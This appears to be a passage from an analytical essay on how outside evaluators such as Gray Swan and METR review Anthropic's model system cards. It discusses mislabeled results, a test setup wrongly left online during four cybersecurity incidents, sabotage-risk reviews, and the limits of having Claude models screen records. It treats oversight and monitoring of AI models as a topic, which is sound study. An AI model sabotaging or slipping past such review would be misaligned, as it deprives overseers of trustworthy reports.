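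But outside tests also have faults. The company Gray Swan discovered that it had mislabeled some results it supplied for earlier cards, marking them as showing Claude 5 models without extended reasoning when the reasoning had been on. One outside partner had built all the tests in which the four cybersecurity incidents occurred, and a misconfiguration had left those tests connected to the internet. Still, an outside tester's mistakes are less likely to match the developer's, though this advantage shrinks if the tester also relies on Claude to read the records.

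Outside involvement can even reduce what the public learns. In Mythos 5's assessment, the Mythos 5.1 card should have described two observations separately. Both came from external partners, and Anthropic explained that it needed the partners' approval to describe them.

METR has taken on several of these roles. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, together with METR's review of it. Claude models later did the same job for the system cards, but unlike METR, they were trained by the company whose work they were reviewing. METR also tested Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up AI research, and the results were consistent with Anthropic's low estimate of that risk. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the card for Mythos 5.2 includes a METR report on the model's capabilities.

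METR's investigation of the four incidents goes further, because its agreement with Anthropic lets it read records from outside the period in which they occurred and interview employees, who may share confidential information with it. The first term is eight weeks, and both sides have to agree to an extension. People could not read 9.2 million records in that time, but they could read a sample of those that Claude cleared, and choose the sample without telling Anthropic which records they want.
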